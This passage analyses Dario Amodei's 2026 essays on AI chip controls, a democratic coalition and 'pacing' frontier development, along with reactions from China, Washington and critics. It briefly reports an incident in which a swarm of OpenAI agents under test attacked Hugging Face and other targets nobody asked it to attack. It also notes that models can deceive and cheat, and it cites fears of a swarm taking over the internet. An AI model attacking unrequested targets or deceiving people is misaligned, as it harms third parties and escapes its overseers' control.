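Amodei returned to the entente idea in June 2026, without using the name, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another and share AI's economic benefits. He praised two of the chip bills before Congress as a good first step.

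The coalition's terms of entry were clearer than in 2024. Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs, and Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join. For the Chinese Communist Party, rejecting AI-powered repression would mean giving up tools it already relies on to stay in power. If it refused, the coalition would "contain and outcompete" it.

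The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objected to this logic three months before Chinese state media used the same phrase. Another objection, a cosmopolitan one, is that people whose governments stay outside the coalition would go without its chips, and perhaps without some of the medicine and growth that come with them, although most had no say in the decision.

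Amodei thanked Matheny and Nick Beckstead for comments on the draft. Beckstead had led the FTX Future Fund when Aschenbrenner worked there. The acknowledgement shows that these people still read one another's work, though not who persuaded whom.

| Text | What it asks for on China | What it says about slowing down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Machines of Loving Grace", October 2024 | A coalition with military superiority and an offer to share benefits | Democracies should scale up quickly |
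| Essay on DeepSeek, January 2025 | Well-enforced chip controls | No proposal |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", January 2026 | No sales of chips, tools or data centres | A slight moderation, paid for out of the lead |
| 2028 paper, May 2026 | Closed loopholes and action against distillation | No proposal, but a close race would make caution harder |
| "Policy on the AI Exponential", June 2026 | A coalition that denies chips to adversaries | Government power to block unsafe models |

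The call for chip controls hardly changed over these two years, but the reasons given for it multiplied. Until September 2026, none of these texts proposed that developers hold back the growth of AI capabilities as a general policy.

### The pacing letter and the September essay

The word "pacing" comes from "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter that employees of AI companies signed at the end of July 2026. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) lists Anthropic as a signatory and contrasts this with the company's absence from another letter that month, in which Nvidia and more than 100 companies opposed restrictions on open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, and some of the strongest are Chinese.

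The letter might have had little effect if a swarm of OpenAI's agents had not attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The agents were supposed to be taking a test. In a discussion for ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Jasmine Sun said that public anger over data centres had then merged with the fear of misaligned agents. By early September an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

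In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the swarm had attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

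He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models were then so weak that studying their alignment was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Pacing, as he defines it, doesn't mean that training stops. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm it. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

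1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

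In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling, remote access and distillation. He wrote that "Global pacing will require cooperation with China," as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world".

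### How the two demands fit together

According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Those projects would take risks that American companies avoid. If they succeeded anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. On this view, denying China chips extends the American lead and so leaves more time to slow down.

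On this reasoning, the first two steps involve no contradiction, because they need no agreement with Beijing and chip controls make them safer. Only the third step requires China to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. Anthropic justifies this by pointing to leverage, and its 2028 paper claims that safety talks go best when the United States has a large advantage.

Bauschard finds a different inconsistency. Amodei says AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but treats it as an obedient tool of the state when he writes about China. Amodei partly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he says that China would face the alignment risks first and would be dangerous "even if they avoid those risks". Bauschard also points out that drones need factories, minerals and trained crews, not just good software. Amodei had considered this in 2025 and drawn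 the opposite conclusion, that China's strength in manufacturing would put it ahead if its AI were equal to America's.

A more serious difficulty is that the American lead is too short to give Amodei the extra year or two he hopes for. In Part 2, as quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his own rule, slowing down for a year would use up the whole lead, and slowing down for two would be impossible. Tighter controls could help, but chips already in China will keep working, and Anthropic promises a lead of 12 to 24 months only by 2028. The dangerous swarm might arrive before then, by the spring or autumn of 2027.

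Amodei could partly avoid this problem by relaxing the rule. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as much as Anthropic says, slowing progress at the American frontier would slow them too, as ChinaTalk has argued. Democracies could then slow down by more than their lead. But that dependence would also make China less threatening than the essay suggests, and the case for denial less urgent.

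The third step is weaker still because Amodei doesn't say what China would get. He rules out concessions on chips, which might be what Beijing wants most from Washington. Salib would at least use the threat of tighter restrictions to bargain for Chinese restraint. Amodei wants the restrictions whatever China does, so China would gain no access to chips by showing restraint.

As a precedent, he cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which led to the first limits on American and Soviet missiles in 1972. Those talks succeeded after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity with the United States in nuclear forces. The precedent shows that bitter rivals can accept limits, but it counts against the idea that they do so most readily when one has a commanding advantage.

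### Beijing's response

Chinese officials and state media responded within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony". Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

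A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Laurie Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* also quotes the editorial's one argument about safety, that excluding China from global innovation would make a loss of control more likely. The editorial gave no evidence for this. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang made the more obvious complaint, that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

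Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while cutting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" One possible answer is the incident channel that the two governments agreed to later that month, which requires little of either side. Lee's question is much harder to answer for an agreement that limits training.

Despite the rejection, China's government also saw risks in AI. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own, warning that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses at scale and use them against China's infrastructure, and that AI in hostile hands threatened the country's political system. KPBS names Anthropic and OpenAI as makers of the technology that worried him. Chen and Amodei both feared powerful AI in the other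 country's hands, so they could perhaps agree on protecting infrastructure, but the same fear gives each side a reason to keep building AI.

The essay's tone may have made things worse. In *Anthropic's CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argued that nobody can expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but concedes that it didn't test political leaders. But Xi asked Trump for cooperation on AI two months later, so the essay evidently didn't stop China from seeking it.

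### Responses in Washington and among safety advocates

Trump objected for almost the opposite reason. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he called the demands for government action a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Beijing read the essay as a plan to contain China, while Trump's supporters read it as a plan to let China win. The Global Times was reacting to the chip controls, and Leavy to the slowdown.

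Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the rival chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. OpenAI said it would also admit outside evaluators. Alberto found that some readers considered the essay a marketing ploy, while others thought its proposal was nowhere near strong enough.

Within AI safety, the argument was largely about whether pacing goes far enough. People who want a halt could point to Amodei's own statement that training would continue. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued on ChinaTalk's podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to say how fast anyone should be moving, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". The measurement problem would be much worse between two governments. Inspectors can count chips, but Washington and Beijing would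 have to agree on how to measure capability before either could accuse the other of exceeding a limit on it.

### The commercial interest

Many critics think the policy serves Anthropic's interests too well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares, claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company benefits from a rule that preserves companies' relative positions. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but concludes that the industry should not regulate itself.

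Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which are often much cheaper. Restricting distillation and foreign access to chips would weaken those competitors. Fewer Chinese buyers would also leave more chips for American companies, including Anthropic.

But self-interest doesn't explain everything. Refusing Chinese-owned customers costs Anthropic sales, and attacking Nvidia's exports annoys one of its industry's main suppliers. Amodei also asks for rules that would bind his own company, including one that would let the government block its models. Self-interest and belief would both lead Anthropic to support chip controls, so its support is little evidence of which is stronger. How it acts on pacing is a better test, because delay hurts the company itself.

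### The position in December 2026

Anthropic had given some evidence on that by the time Part 2 appeared on 30 November. It had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would continue if the work was unfinished. The company also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of the lead over China that he described.

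In the second essay, Amodei turned from voluntary steps to legislation. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic set itself a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, noted the difference and reported that Anthropic's shares, which had recently begun trading, rose about 8% on the news. Investors evidently did not expect these limits to hurt the company much.

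Amodei again argued that the United States should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new channel for reporting incidents but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic continued to back the three chip bills.

The speed limit brings back the problem of the budget. An American law would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, as Freedom Bunker noted somewhat sarcastically. The time lost is hard to estimate, because a company could keep using its older models for research during the wait. American rivals may matter sooner than Chinese ones. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 since mid-October, while Anthropic was holding back.

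In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agreed with much of what Amodei said about China, including that Washington has other ways to restrain it and that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also supported the three bills, based on what he knew of them. He thought the American lead was larger than Amodei did, at least in the sense that China would struggle to advance the frontier alone. But he found no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would recognise that it can't.

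Mowshowitz also repeated Scott Alexander's question of whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. If he would, he and MIRI disagree about whether China would agree to a halt and keep to it, and better verification could settle much of that disagreement. If he would not, because he thinks AI's benefits are worth the remaining risk, China is not his main reason for opposing a pause.
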